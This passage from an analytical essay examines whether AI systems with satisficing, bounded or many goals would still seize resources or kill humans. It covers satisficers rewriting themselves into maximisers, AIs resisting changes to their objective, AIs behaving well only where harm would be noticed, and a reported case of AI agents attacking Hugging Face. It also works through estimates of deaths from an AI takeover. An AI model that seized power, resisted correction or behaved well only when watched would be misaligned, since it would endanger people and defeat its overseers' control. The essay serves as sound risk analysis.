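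Even an AI that could be completely satisfied might treat humans as a threat, because they could build a rival superintelligence that wanted the same resources. The AI would also start on Earth, and might use up the planet's resources even if its goal didn't require that. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that wants only a few solar systems and doesn't care about humans. The most straightforward way to reach those solar systems might leave the Earth uninhabitable.

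Young doubts that uncertainty leads to open-ended behaviour. He says current models don't seem to reason about minimising uncertainty, and that the idea of an AI becoming a maximiser for this reason "isn't empirically grounded, so far". This matches how models behave in most everyday use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face five months later are only a partial exception. They did doubt that they had succeeded, but their doubt was about a specific check, and they were not trying to raise their confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%.

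### Satisficers

Developers might try to avoid these problems by building a satisficer, an agent that looks for a good enough outcome and then stops. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argues that this may not work. His satisficer stops when its expected utility reaches a target. If each paperclip is worth one point and the target is 9, it stops once it is 90% sure it has made ten. It does not make more or keep counting the ones it has.

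One problem with a satisficer is that it could reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, so by the satisficer's own measure, having a maximiser is at least as good as having another satisficer. If working out a plan is hard and rewriting its own code is easy, the rewrite may be the simplest way to reach the target.

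Commenters on Armstrong's post objected that an agent whose target is already within reach has no reason to rewrite itself. Armstrong replied that it has no reason not to, either, since a satisficer is indifferent between two plans that are both good enough. A commenter then described a case in which the agent does have a reason to change. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. She would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5 on average, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect nine on average, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser.

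Sally could avoid the rewrite by choosing a complete strategy before the toss, including a plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that plans well would often behave like a maximiser anyway. But another commenter pointed out that when several strategies meet the target, she can use another rule to choose among them. A satisficer that has an easy target and always chooses the least disruptive strategy that meets it could remain quite different from a maximiser.

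The argument also depends on how one defines "good enough". Armstrong's satisficer would accept an absurd gamble, such as a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. An agent that gained nothing from paperclips beyond the ninth would reject that gamble and make nine. Armstrong regards this agent as a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and it might count its nine paperclips forever to be sure of them, which his satisficer would not do.

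Having many goals doesn't prevent an agent from rewriting itself as a maximiser. A commenter suggested that an agent with targets for several things would be safer, because maximising one could ruin the others. Armstrong answered that such an agent can combine its targets into a single measure, the amount by which the goal that is doing worst exceeds its target. An agent with a hundred goals, each with a target of five units, can stop at 500 units. If it turns itself into a maximiser of the combined measure, it will divide any further resources equally among the goals and never stop. The commenter still thought that an agent with hundreds of targets would find it harder to neglect things that humans value, though that depends on what the goals are and how they interact.

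Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about laziness in *Can we just make it lazy?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, where they say that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium". A lazy superintelligence might build an AI that wasn't lazy, just as a lazy person might save herself effort by creating a much harder-working servant if she could do so easily. The new AI could then carry on after its maker was satisfied. This requires the maker to be careless about what it builds, as well as lazy. An AI that also wanted to leave few lasting effects would have a reason to build in an off switch, but someone would have to give the AI that extra goal.

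Some researchers are trying to design agents that don't have this problem. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces algorithms designed to make the expected value of a quantity equal a given target. An agent aiming for an average of exactly nine paperclips would have no use for a servant that made as many as it could, because the servant would overshoot. The agent might still build a powerful servant to hit the target, but that servant would not aim to turn the planet into paperclips.

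Developers would also have to get a trained system to pursue the limited goal they had in mind. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, rewarded simple agents for relieving three needs: seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. An agent could earn at most 0.75 points in total from relieving these needs, and up to about one more point from a task that involved finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Metoyer then gave the agents a button that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

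The limit on the reward should have discouraged this failure. Metoyer calculated that the best plan was to press the button once or twice and then complete the task, but the agents didn't learn this plan and kept acting almost at random. Subtracting 0.1 points for each press solved the problem in every run. These were small agents in a grid world, and they didn't seize anything, but their behavior shows that knowing a reward is bounded is not enough to predict what a trained agent will do.

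### Wanting more and taking more

An agent that wants more resources may still not take them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses the objection that an extreme amount of power or resources doesn't generally serve an agent's goal better than a moderate amount, because gathering power takes time away from specialised work, which may often achieve more. The paper still considers it plausible that extreme amounts remain useful, particularly for an AI that isn't confined to one body, and accepts that they would promote many open-ended goals better than moderate amounts.

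But even an agent that would benefit from extreme amounts of resources has to consider how it could get them. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer might make very modest requests, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and could lead to its defeat. The AIs that Forethought recommends would always prefer more resources to fewer, other things being equal, but they would choose $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100. An AI that valued every dollar equally would take the gamble.

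## Whether an agent's goals hold one another back

An agent might leave useful resources alone because taking them would set back another of its goals. If so, an AI that had a use for every power station on Earth could still be safer with many goals than with a narrow set.

### The case for mutual restraint

Thorstad gives an everyday example of goals holding one another back: he wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about things besides money. He admits that he might sometimes compromise his scruples, but says he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain. He also thinks most people don't want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail. An AI with similar values could know exactly how useful power is and still not seize it.

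Heylighen, who argues that intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant, also describes how values restrain one another in evolved minds. In his account, an animal's behaviour is governed by several drives rather than a single score. Hunger, fear and attachment each respond to different parts of its situation, and when one favours an extreme course, the others tend to moderate it. An animal that hears a twig crack may suddenly become afraid and flee from something it was approaching. People eat freely when hungry and remember their diets when they are not. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is useful because it helps organisms adapt to events that no amount of intelligence could have predicted.

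He draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who argued that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within limits, not pushing one number as high as possible. A human body, for example, has to regulate its temperature, water and blood sugar at once. A change that greatly improves one can still kill the person if it pushes another too far.

Heylighen sees a rudimentary version of this in language models. When someone asks about climate change, a model typically describes several strategies instead of a single best one. But a model that lists several points of view in an answer won't necessarily balance them when it acts.

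### What the other goals are about

Thorstad's values keep him from robbing a bank because they concern the people the robbery would hurt. Suppose the stolen money would advance his personal goals by 50 points in total, but the harm and unfairness would set back his values by 80 points, so he doesn't rob the bank. Now suppose he has ten more personal wants, such as a yacht and a racehorse, and the money would advance each by 5 points. The gain rises to 100 points, so if he just adds up the points, he robs the bank. His goals have become more complex, but each new one gives him more reason to rob the bank because the money would help him achieve it.

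Thorstad doubts that developers would build an AI whose other goals outweighed its concern for humans in this way. He may be right, but then the safety comes from how much the AI cares about humans, not from how many goals it has.

The competing drives that Heylighen describes mostly protect the animal that has them. Fear may stop a fox from taking a chicken while the farmer is nearby, but no drive stops the fox for the chicken's sake. Human values do extend to others, but they often fail to restrain powerful people. Heylighen mentions the wars, coups and poisonings carried out by would-be Roman emperors, medieval kings and modern dictators. He blames a competitive drive that natural selection gave humans and that he thinks AI lacks. But these rulers presumably had about as many different wants as anyone else, and those wants did not stop them.

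An AI with two goals can also neglect one of them. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue keys as well as open chests, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He points out that this was a very simple system and any current language model could explain why the strategy was a mistake.

### Learned side constraints

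Thorstad may not weigh the costs and benefits of robbing a bank. Most people never calculate whether a murder would be worth it, because they treat murder as ruled out. Such a rule is a side constraint, a limit on the means an agent will use, whatever the gain. It differs from a strong desire to prevent something. An agent that wanted as few bank robberies as possible would commit one to prevent two, while an agent with a side constraint against robbery would refuse.

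An AI trained on human text might learn side constraints much as people do. People who write about starting a company or winning an election usually assume that murder is ruled out. A model that learns human goals from such writing could learn their usual limits too. Heylighen treats some human values as absolute limits of this kind, such as the rule that parents must never sexually abuse their children. Developers can reinforce such limits by training a model to refuse certain requests, then fixing the weaknesses that experts find when they try to make it misbehave.

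But a system can behave well throughout training without having learned the intended constraint. If every test takes place where developers would notice harm, an AI that never harms people will behave the same as one that avoids harm only when it might be caught. An AI may also not learn a limit that was never needed during training. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and then caused deforestation in new environments.

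Thorstad replies that training on a wider range of situations makes such failures rarer, as it does in humans. This seems plausible for robbery and murder, which people have written about extensively, but less so for things no human has been able to do, such as covering a continent with solar panels. Knowing about a limit also doesn't guarantee that an AI will respect it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised the attack as unethical and joined anyway. Developers have a commercial reason to weaken any constraint that often stops a system from finishing its work.

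### What an objective leaves out

A goal or constraint can be relied on to protect only the things it covers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warns in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values, which can be terrible if people care about one of them. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food.

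*Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a formal version of this problem from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In that model, a human cares about L things and always prefers more of each. The things compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level. The human gives an AI a fixed objective that counts only J of them, where J is less than L, and more of any counted thing always raises the AI's score. The AI then raises its score step by step as far as it can.

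Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, everything the AI's objective leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of those things were any higher, the AI could reduce it slightly and raise its score by using the freed resources for something the objective includes, so the state would not be final. The proof works for any number of things in the objective, as long as at least one is left out.

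Suppose 100 units of resources are divided among ten things that matter to humans. Each thing adds the square root of its units to human utility, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The AI's utility follows the same formula but includes only the things the AI values.

| Things the AI counts | Units for each of them | Units for each of the others | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
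| 5 | 20 | 0 | 22.4 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | None left out | 31.6 |

Here a richer objective is much better for humans, and an AI that counts nine of the ten things achieves about 95% of the maximum. This result assumes that having more of the other nine can make up for losing the tenth. That assumption fails if the tenth is breathable air, in which case the AI that counts nine things kills everyone, as does the AI that counts one.

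A second theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit. An uncounted thing must be able to fall far enough, and any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad for humans overall. The second condition can hold when extra amounts of each thing become less valuable or take more resources to produce. The square-root example doesn't qualify, because nothing can fall below zero units and running out of something lowers utility by only a limited amount. If human utility used logarithms instead, each tenfold cut in the tenth thing would lower it by another 2.3 points, with no limit. The AI would keep cutting, even though the other nine things would gain almost nothing.

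The harm may not show at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content, where the designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. Human utility is the sum of the four levels, which can't go below zero and whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the levels start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the system's score is the sum of revenue and engagement alone. Human utility starts at 18. It could rise to 20, the highest possible, as all four levels reach 5. It could then fall to 14.1 as the system pushes revenue and engagement to 7.1 each and the other two to zero. The system's score rises the whole time, from 6 to 10 to 14.1.

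Someone who stopped the system halfway would be very pleased with it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several on limiting how hard an AI optimises.

The theorems do not cover satiable objectives. If each of nine counted things needs only 8 units, the AI uses 72 of the 100 and has no reason to take the 10 that the tenth thing needs. The model also leaves out cases where the AI needs something it doesn't value. An AI that counts food but not bees would protect bees as long as they were the best way to pollinate its crops.

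A modest target doesn't always solve the problem, however, because an AI may keep using resources to make sure of it, like the AI that guards its red car. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an AI that wants to make exactly 15 widgets. If v is the number of widgets and the AI's utility is −(v − 15)², its expected utility is

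−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²,

where E(v) is the average number of widgets and var(v) measures how much the number varies. A factory that averages 15 with a variance of 4 scores −4. If the AI took control of its suppliers and cut the variance to 0.01, it would score −0.01. An AI that kept many variables near target values, somewhat as Ashby described, could have a similar reason to control whatever disturbed any of them. This would benefit humans only if the variables and targets suited human needs.

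### Rules for combining goals

Even when an AI has a goal that covers something humans need, how much of it the AI preserves depends on how it combines that goal with its others. Suppose an AI controls 100 units of land, 70 of which are forest that people depend on. It wants land for computers and also values forest for its own sake, but gives forest 90% as much weight. The table shows how much forest remains under different rules for combining these goals, both with these two goals alone and with eight more that need land and each have the same weight as computers.

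| Rule | Forest left with two goals | Forest left with ten goals |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, every unit worth the same | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, value grows with the square root | 45 | 8 |
| At least 20 units for each goal, then a weighted sum with every unit worth the same | 20 | Unclear, because there isn't enough land |
| Never clear forest | 70 | 70 |
| No fixed rule | Varies | Varies |

With a simple weighted sum, a unit of land is worth 1 point as computers and 0.9 as forest, so the AI clears the whole forest even though it values forest almost as much as computers. If the value of each use instead grows with the square root of its land, each goal gets land in proportion to the square of its weight, and 45 units of forest survive. The eight extra goals reduce this to 8 because they all compete with the forest for land, so making the AI's goals richer leaves the people who depend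 on the forest worse off.

A minimum level protects the forest from a stronger goal, but minimums can conflict. Ten goals that each need 20 units need 200 in total. If the AI has fewer, some goals must fall below their minimums, and the AI needs another rule to decide which.

An absolute constraint preserves all 70 units no matter how many goals the AI has, but it may have gaps. An AI forbidden to clear forest might still divert the river that waters it. The constraint also can't forbid every risk, since almost any action has some small chance of starting a fire. If the AI accepts any risk below 1%, it could take a hundred actions with a 0.9% risk each, and the chance of at least one fire would be about 60%.

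Humans often manage without a fixed rule. Heylighen points out that a shopper can't say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times, or whether it makes sense to add the two at all. People rely on trade-offs, compromises and sometimes chance. This can work well when mistakes are reversible. But suppose the AI puts the forest first in nine years out of ten and clears half of what is left in the other. If the trees don't grow back, about 2 of the 70 units remain after five clearings.

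### Changing the objective over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies for an incomplete objective, one of which is for the AI to leave everything the objective omits unchanged. Any rise in the AI's score is then a real gain for the human, provided the AI scores the things the objective includes as the human would. They acknowledge that this is hard to build, because the AI would have to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of things.

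The other is for the human to update the objective at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the AI would destroy a huge amount of something it doesn't count for a tiny gain in something it does, because the human's best option is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient AI, which reduces an uncounted thing only to free resources for a counted one. The human tells it to count the things that are most valuable to her at the margin, relative to the resources they use. Small changes that raise the AI's score then also make her better off, and she chooses again before larger changes could make her worse off. This works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for her to react.

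Combining the two remedies moves the world toward the best state for the human. Suppose three things have 81, 16 and 3 units, and human utility is again the sum of the square roots. The human tells the AI to count only the best-supplied and worst-supplied things and leave the other alone. The AI evens out those two, giving 42, 16 and 42. She then has it count only the thing with 16 units and one of those with 42, which gives 29, 29 and 42. The next round gives 35.5, 29 and 35.5, and further rounds bring all three closer to the ideal of 33.3.

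The AI never counts more than two of the three things at a time, but it does better than an AI with a fixed objective that always counts the same two and takes everything from the third. A simple objective that humans keep correcting can therefore be safer than a much more complex one that they cannot change.

However, the human has to know how all three things are doing and how much each matters to her. The AI must also let her change its objective, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, but the AI in their model has no way to stop her. A real AI that valued its current objective for its own sake would have a reason to resist, much as the cube maker refuses to adopt a desire for happiness. It would accept corrections more readily if it valued following the human's latest instructions, or had a side constraint against interfering with them.

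### Wants that protect humans by luck

An AI with 200 alien wants might protect some human needs by accident. A liking for undisturbed oceans, for example, might save the fish that people eat. Suppose humans can't live without ten things, and each want has an independent 1% chance of protecting each one. The chance that at least one want protects a given thing is about 87%, but the chance that all ten are protected is only about 24%. For an AI with ten wants, the chance that all ten are protected is less than one in ten billion.

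The 1% is invented and probably generous, and the calculation ignores whether the protective wants are strong enough to outweigh the rest. More wants make lucky protection more likely in this model, but they also add competition for the same land and energy. A single want for people to keep whatever they need would cover all ten things, as would a side constraint against taking those things away. An AI with either would be safer than one with hundreds of wants about other things, as long as the want or constraint was strong enough to hold when going against it would be very useful.

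## Goals that include humans, and the cost of sparing them

An AI that prefers to leave people what they need will do so only if that preference outweighs whatever the AI gives up. If a superintelligence gives up almost nothing by sparing humanity, even a very weak preference could be enough. Writers on AI risk disagree about both how much an AI would give up by sparing humans and how much it would care about them.

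### The price in sunlight

A superintelligence that could always use more energy might surround the Sun with a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors that captures nearly all of its light. Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), puts the cost of the gap at about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The figure is easy to check. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth catches a disc of it with an area of πr², where r is Earth's radius. Earth's share is therefore

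πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d².

With r = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

Keeping people alive would take much less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, while Earth receives about 170 million gigawatts of sunlight. Even if crops turned only 1% of the light into food, feeding everyone would take about 1/2,000 of that sunlight. Yudkowsky uses the 800-gigawatt figure to argue that the size of the solar system is irrelevant. An AI that cared about people could support them on a small part of Earth's own sunlight, but without that concern it would have no reason to leave a gap for light to reach Earth, however much the Sun gives out.

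These figures hold only if the Sun keeps shining. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains nearly all the mass within four light-years, and that most of the energy a computer could use is stored as mass. An AI that dismantled the Sun for its matter would leave Earth in the dark, but sparing the Sun would mean giving up nearly all the matter nearby.

The AI could instead replace the light. Fusing about 270 kilograms of hydrogen per second would release as much energy as Earth now receives, and doing so for a billion years would use about four trillionths of the Sun's mass. The AI would also have to keep Earth in a suitable orbit, and it would do any of this only if it wanted people to survive.

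### Delay and rivals

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thinks the main burden of sparing humans would be delay. Lost sunlight would probably matter less. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or tear up the biosphere along the way. To keep people alive, it would have to pause while it moved them into shelters, or do more of its building in space. Greenblatt thinks this would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Even a short delay matters to an AI that wants resources from distant galaxies, because the universe is expanding and those galaxies keep passing out of reach. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use. The AI would give up more to preserve Earth's environment than to shelter people, but storing people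 as software might take only about a trillionth of its eventual resources.

For an AI that could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth is an entire galaxy, with perhaps 100 billion stars. Earth receives less than a billionth of the output of one star. Losing a galaxy to the delay would therefore mean losing about 2 × 10²⁰ times as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight.

Humans who had built one superintelligence might build another. Suppose that leaving humans free carried a one-in-a-million chance of a rival AI that took half of everything. The expected loss would be one part in two million, which is 500 times a billionth. Soares thinks it would be easier for an AI to kill people than to monitor them closely enough to stop them. Others reply that an AI would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every human. To bring the expected loss below a billionth, those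 guards would have to reduce the chance of a successful rival to less than one in 500 million.

### Whether a little kindness is enough

In 2023, Soares argued that an AI with no interest in humans would kill them even if it could find far more energy elsewhere, since it could use both sources, as in his model with Benson-Tilsen. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied that a superintelligence might not be completely indifferent. Because it would gain so little by killing everyone, even a tiny preference for keeping humans alive could lead it to spare them.

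As evidence, Christiano pointed to humans, who he thinks spend more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of creatures too weak to demand anything. He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would care a million times less than that. He also argued that an AI with many untidy preferences is more likely to have a kind one. This is probably the most direct argument that complex goals would protect humans. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023).

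In that post, Soares separates narrow human desires, such as his own for vanilla ice cream, from broad ones, such as the desire for everyone to have ice cream they enjoy and for alien minds to get whatever they want. He values the broad desires highly and says he would be happy with a future full of strange minds having their own kinds of fun. But he points out that these are human desires too, and that an AI could lack them as easily as it could lack a taste for vanilla. Christiano did not dispute that giving an AI such values takes some effort. Another commenter agreed, but thought it hard to rule out that it takes very little.

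Yudkowsky's essay compares a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of about $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's output corresponds to $77 of that fortune, but Arnault won't send $77 to a stranger who asks for it. Even if he handed out $77 at random until he ran out of money, he could pay for only about 2.2 billion things, and there are far more things he could spend it on. Similarly, an AI with many goals might give a billionth of its resources to each of a billion projects, none of which is the survival of humanity.

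Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, enough for more than a million gifts of $77. Another suggested a fairer comparison, in which Arnault takes over a company that earns its founder $77 a year and builds it into one that earns $170 billion, and the founder then asks to keep the $77 as a pension. Most people would find it harder to refuse the founder than a stranger.

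The pension example shows that humans could have a special claim on an AI's attention, because they would already be there and would have built the AI. But such claims would make a difference only if the AI cared about them. One commenter imagined a later AI replying that it had countless predecessors, all of which would want an Earth of their own if humans got one.

### How much an AI would have to care

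How strongly an AI must want humans to survive in order to spare them depends on how it values everything else. Suppose an AI can reach 10²⁰ stars, in a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, and assigns one point to humanity's survival. The table shows how many points its other goals would lose if it gave up Earth's sunlight, and how many if the delay made it lose a galaxy.

| How the AI's other goals value stars | Loss from giving up the sunlight | Loss from giving up a galaxy |
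|---|---|---|
| One point per star | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 billion |
| Square root of the number of stars | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 |
| Natural logarithm of the number of stars | 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Already satisfied | 0 | 0 |

The AI would spare humanity in every row if doing so meant giving up only sunlight, but only in the last two rows if it meant giving up a galaxy. So how easily an AI's other goals are satiated can matter more than exactly how strongly it cares about humans.

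Greenblatt defines slight caring as a willingness to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large those are. An AI that cares about humans this way would, by definition, give up the resources needed to spare them. But an AI could instead have a fixed amount of concern, which becomes trivial next to what it could do with a galaxy. One of Greenblatt's commenters describes an AI that loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it can use. Killing eight billion people would cancel out the points from eight million stars. The commenter thought this AI would slow down to save humans, but it wouldn't if the delay meant losing a galaxy.

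Keeping people alive may also become more expensive as the AI builds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI that would pay a dollar for a person's survival. Today, the air that person breathes is free. If machines are taking Earth apart, she needs a sealed habitat with its own air and food, which costs more than a dollar.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chimpanzees, which lose habitat even to people who like them. This shows that being liked by a more intelligent species is not enough to protect a species when the more intelligent one also wants its land. The example is weaker evidence about what would happen if saving the animals required giving up almost nothing.

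Suppose a farming community would give up 1% of its land for chimpanzees, but saving their forest would take 10%. The farmers would clear the forest even though they sincerely care about the chimpanzees. If sparing humanity takes a billionth of an AI's resources, an AI that cared as much as the farmers would be willing to give up ten million times that amount. What happens to chimpanzees therefore depends partly on how many resources it takes to help them, so Christiano can accept the comparison and still keep his argument.

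The comparison is also misleading because humanity doesn't act as one agent. The people who clear a forest may be poor, while the people who most want to save chimpanzees live on another continent. A single superintelligence that cared about humans wouldn't have to persuade anyone or raise money to protect them.

In other ways, humans could be worse off than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees can't build a rival to humanity, but humans might build a rival to a superintelligence. People also can't turn a forest into a better version of what they like about chimpanzees, whereas a superintelligence might think it could improve on humans. For comparison, the number of horses fell sharply after people invented cars, and many of the remaining horses are there because people enjoy having them around.

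One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared Earth to a national park, since it makes up only about 0.2% of the planets' mass. Another replied that parks are worth much less than their area suggests, because people tend to protect land that isn't very productive. By that standard, Earth might be an awkward place for a park, because the AI's first factories would be there. An AI in a hurry would therefore want Earth most just when humans needed protection.

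### Care that takes the wrong form

An AI could care about humans and still harm them. Soares doubts that people are kind in the sense Christiano's argument needs, meaning that they would help weak creatures get what those creatures want. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the wishes of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into beings that understood friendship, which he would value more. An AI might treat humans the same way, and humans might consider the result as bad as death.

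Christiano replied that when the creatures people are trying to help hate the plan, most people try another plan or leave the creatures alone. He thinks an AI could have this ordinary kind of respect without working out what humans would want after long reflection. Another commenter doubted that this respect would survive the AI's own reflection, because an AI that thought hard about kindness might see no reason to favour existing people over better ones it could create.

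How people think about animals gives this worry some support. One commenter on Soares's post wants chickens not to suffer and would spend a large part of his resources to end factory farming, but he wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. An AI with the same attitude towards humans might let them die out gently.

An AI could also care about humans in ways that are worse for them than indifference. Another commenter asked why an AI that gave a trillionth of its concern to protecting weak agents wouldn't give another trillionth to enjoying power over them. Christiano answered that he was only disputing the claim that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. He accepted that an AI might well have preferences about humans that conflict with what humans want.

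If more wants give an AI more chances of being kind to humans, they may also give it more chances of harming them. Suppose each want has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of protecting humans, and the same chance of being a want about humans that would ruin their lives.

| Number of wants | At least one protects humans | At least one would ruin their lives | Protection without ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
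| 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 200 | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 63% | 23% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 86% | 12% |

In this model, extra wants help at first, but past a certain point they make harmful wants almost as certain as protective ones. An AI with both kinds might still treat humans well if the protective wants were much stronger. The equal chances in the model are invented, and protective wants might be much more common, because developers try hard to train AIs to be helpful and hardly ever reward cruelty. But a want can be harmful without being cruel. For example, a wish to see humans always smiling would be harmful if the AI satisfied it by rewiring their brains.

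### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt gives rough estimates for these possibilities, assuming that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. In that case, he expects about half of the people now alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. His count of deaths includes anyone an AI changes into a very different person without their informed consent. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the numbers are best used to see which assumptions matter.

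| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including cases of extinction |
| AIs want to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points to the expected deaths.

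His figure for industrial expansion depends on small motives. He thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs will have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive won't be enough. This leaves about a 70% chance that AIs have such a motive and that it is enough. The possibility of stronger motives, and of AIs that don't want to expand quickly, slightly improves the odds that humans are spared.

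A small motive to spare humans could fail in several ways. Competing AIs might be unable to slow down without falling behind. An AI might never get around to something it barely cares about, as often happens with people and organisations. It might also be impatient. An AI that valued resources 1% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.08% of their value by waiting a month, roughly 800,000 times a billionth. A small motive also does little to protect people during the takeover itself, when killing them might help the AI to win.

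Greenblatt's 85% covers both kindness in the AI itself and cases in which someone else, such as aliens it might meet later, would pay it to keep humans alive. In reply to comments, he gave the AI itself a roughly 50% chance of being slightly kind in the necessary way, and later said the chance was somewhat higher. If we replace 85% with 50% and accept his later estimate that small motives fail 15% of the time, the chance that such motives exist and suffice falls from about 72% to 43%. Someone who finds payments from aliens far-fetched should therefore expect many more deaths than Greenblatt does.

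One commenter put the chance that an AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%, with only about 1% coming from preferences it learned in training. The commenter argued that developers who could make an AI care about humans in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. Greenblatt thinks this kind of weak caring could arise without much effort, as it did in humans. An AI that learns what it wants from human text seems more likely to care about humans than one that learns only from rewards for finishing tasks, but nobody has shown that it would still care after gaining the power to take over.

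### Keeping humans because they are interesting

Elon Musk's suggestion that a curious AI would keep humans around because they are interesting is a special case of the argument about small motives. If developers managed to build an AI that valued interesting things for their own sake, it would have a reason not to destroy humanity carelessly. But it would keep humans only if they were more interesting than whatever else it could make from the same matter, and only as long as they stayed interesting.

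An AI interested in humans also wouldn't need all eight billion of them. A statistician can estimate what share of a population has some trait to within about one percentage point by studying 10,000 randomly chosen people, however large the population is. For the current world population, that is one person in 800,000. An AI with subtler questions would need more people, but probably not everyone. It might learn even more by changing them. A biologist fascinated by mice keeps them in cages and breeds them to suit her experiments, and her interest doesn't protect wild mice.

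An AI that had scanned every brain and archive could study humanity from those records, without living people or a habitable Earth. It might also lose interest once it could predict what people would do. A desire that can be satisfied makes an AI safer when the desire is for land or energy, but less reliable when the desire is all that protects humans. Curiosity would be a good safeguard only if the AI stayed interested in real people living freely, and in that case its respect for their freedom would protect them more than its curiosity.

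### A universe full of other minds

Another hopeful argument is that even a paperclip maximiser would fill the universe with something better than paperclips. It would need flexible intelligence to protect its paperclips, because it can't know in advance what threats they will face. It also couldn't keep all of this intelligence in one place. Light takes 4.25 years to reach the nearest other star, so a defender there would wait 8.5 years for an answer from our solar system. The AI would therefore need many separate minds that make their own decisions, and different surroundings would lead them to develop different skills. On this view, many final goals would lead an AI to spread diverse intelligence because doing so is useful.

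The part of the argument about the need for local intelligence is plausible. It is less clear how much matter would go into minds rather than paperclips, since that depends on how dangerous the universe is. It is also unclear whether the minds would be conscious or have lives worth living, since even a very intelligent mind might be miserable if it spent its existence worrying about the safety of paperclips.

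None of this protects existing humans. The AI would design guards for the job rather than use humans, who would be poorly suited to it. The guards would also need energy and matter, which would give the maximiser another reason to use Earth. Someone who cares only about whether the universe contains many varied minds could take some comfort from the argument, but the AI would still need a separate goal or constraint to protect humans.

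### Refusing to take over

All of these arguments assume that an AI decides what to do with the world by weighing outcomes. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues that developers should try to avoid building such an AI. He accepts that if an AI has long-term goals that are even slightly wrong and pursues them extremely hard, the result will probably be a world with almost no value to humans. But he thinks an AI can be safe without the right long-term goals, as long as it follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, for example by seizing power when it gets the chance.

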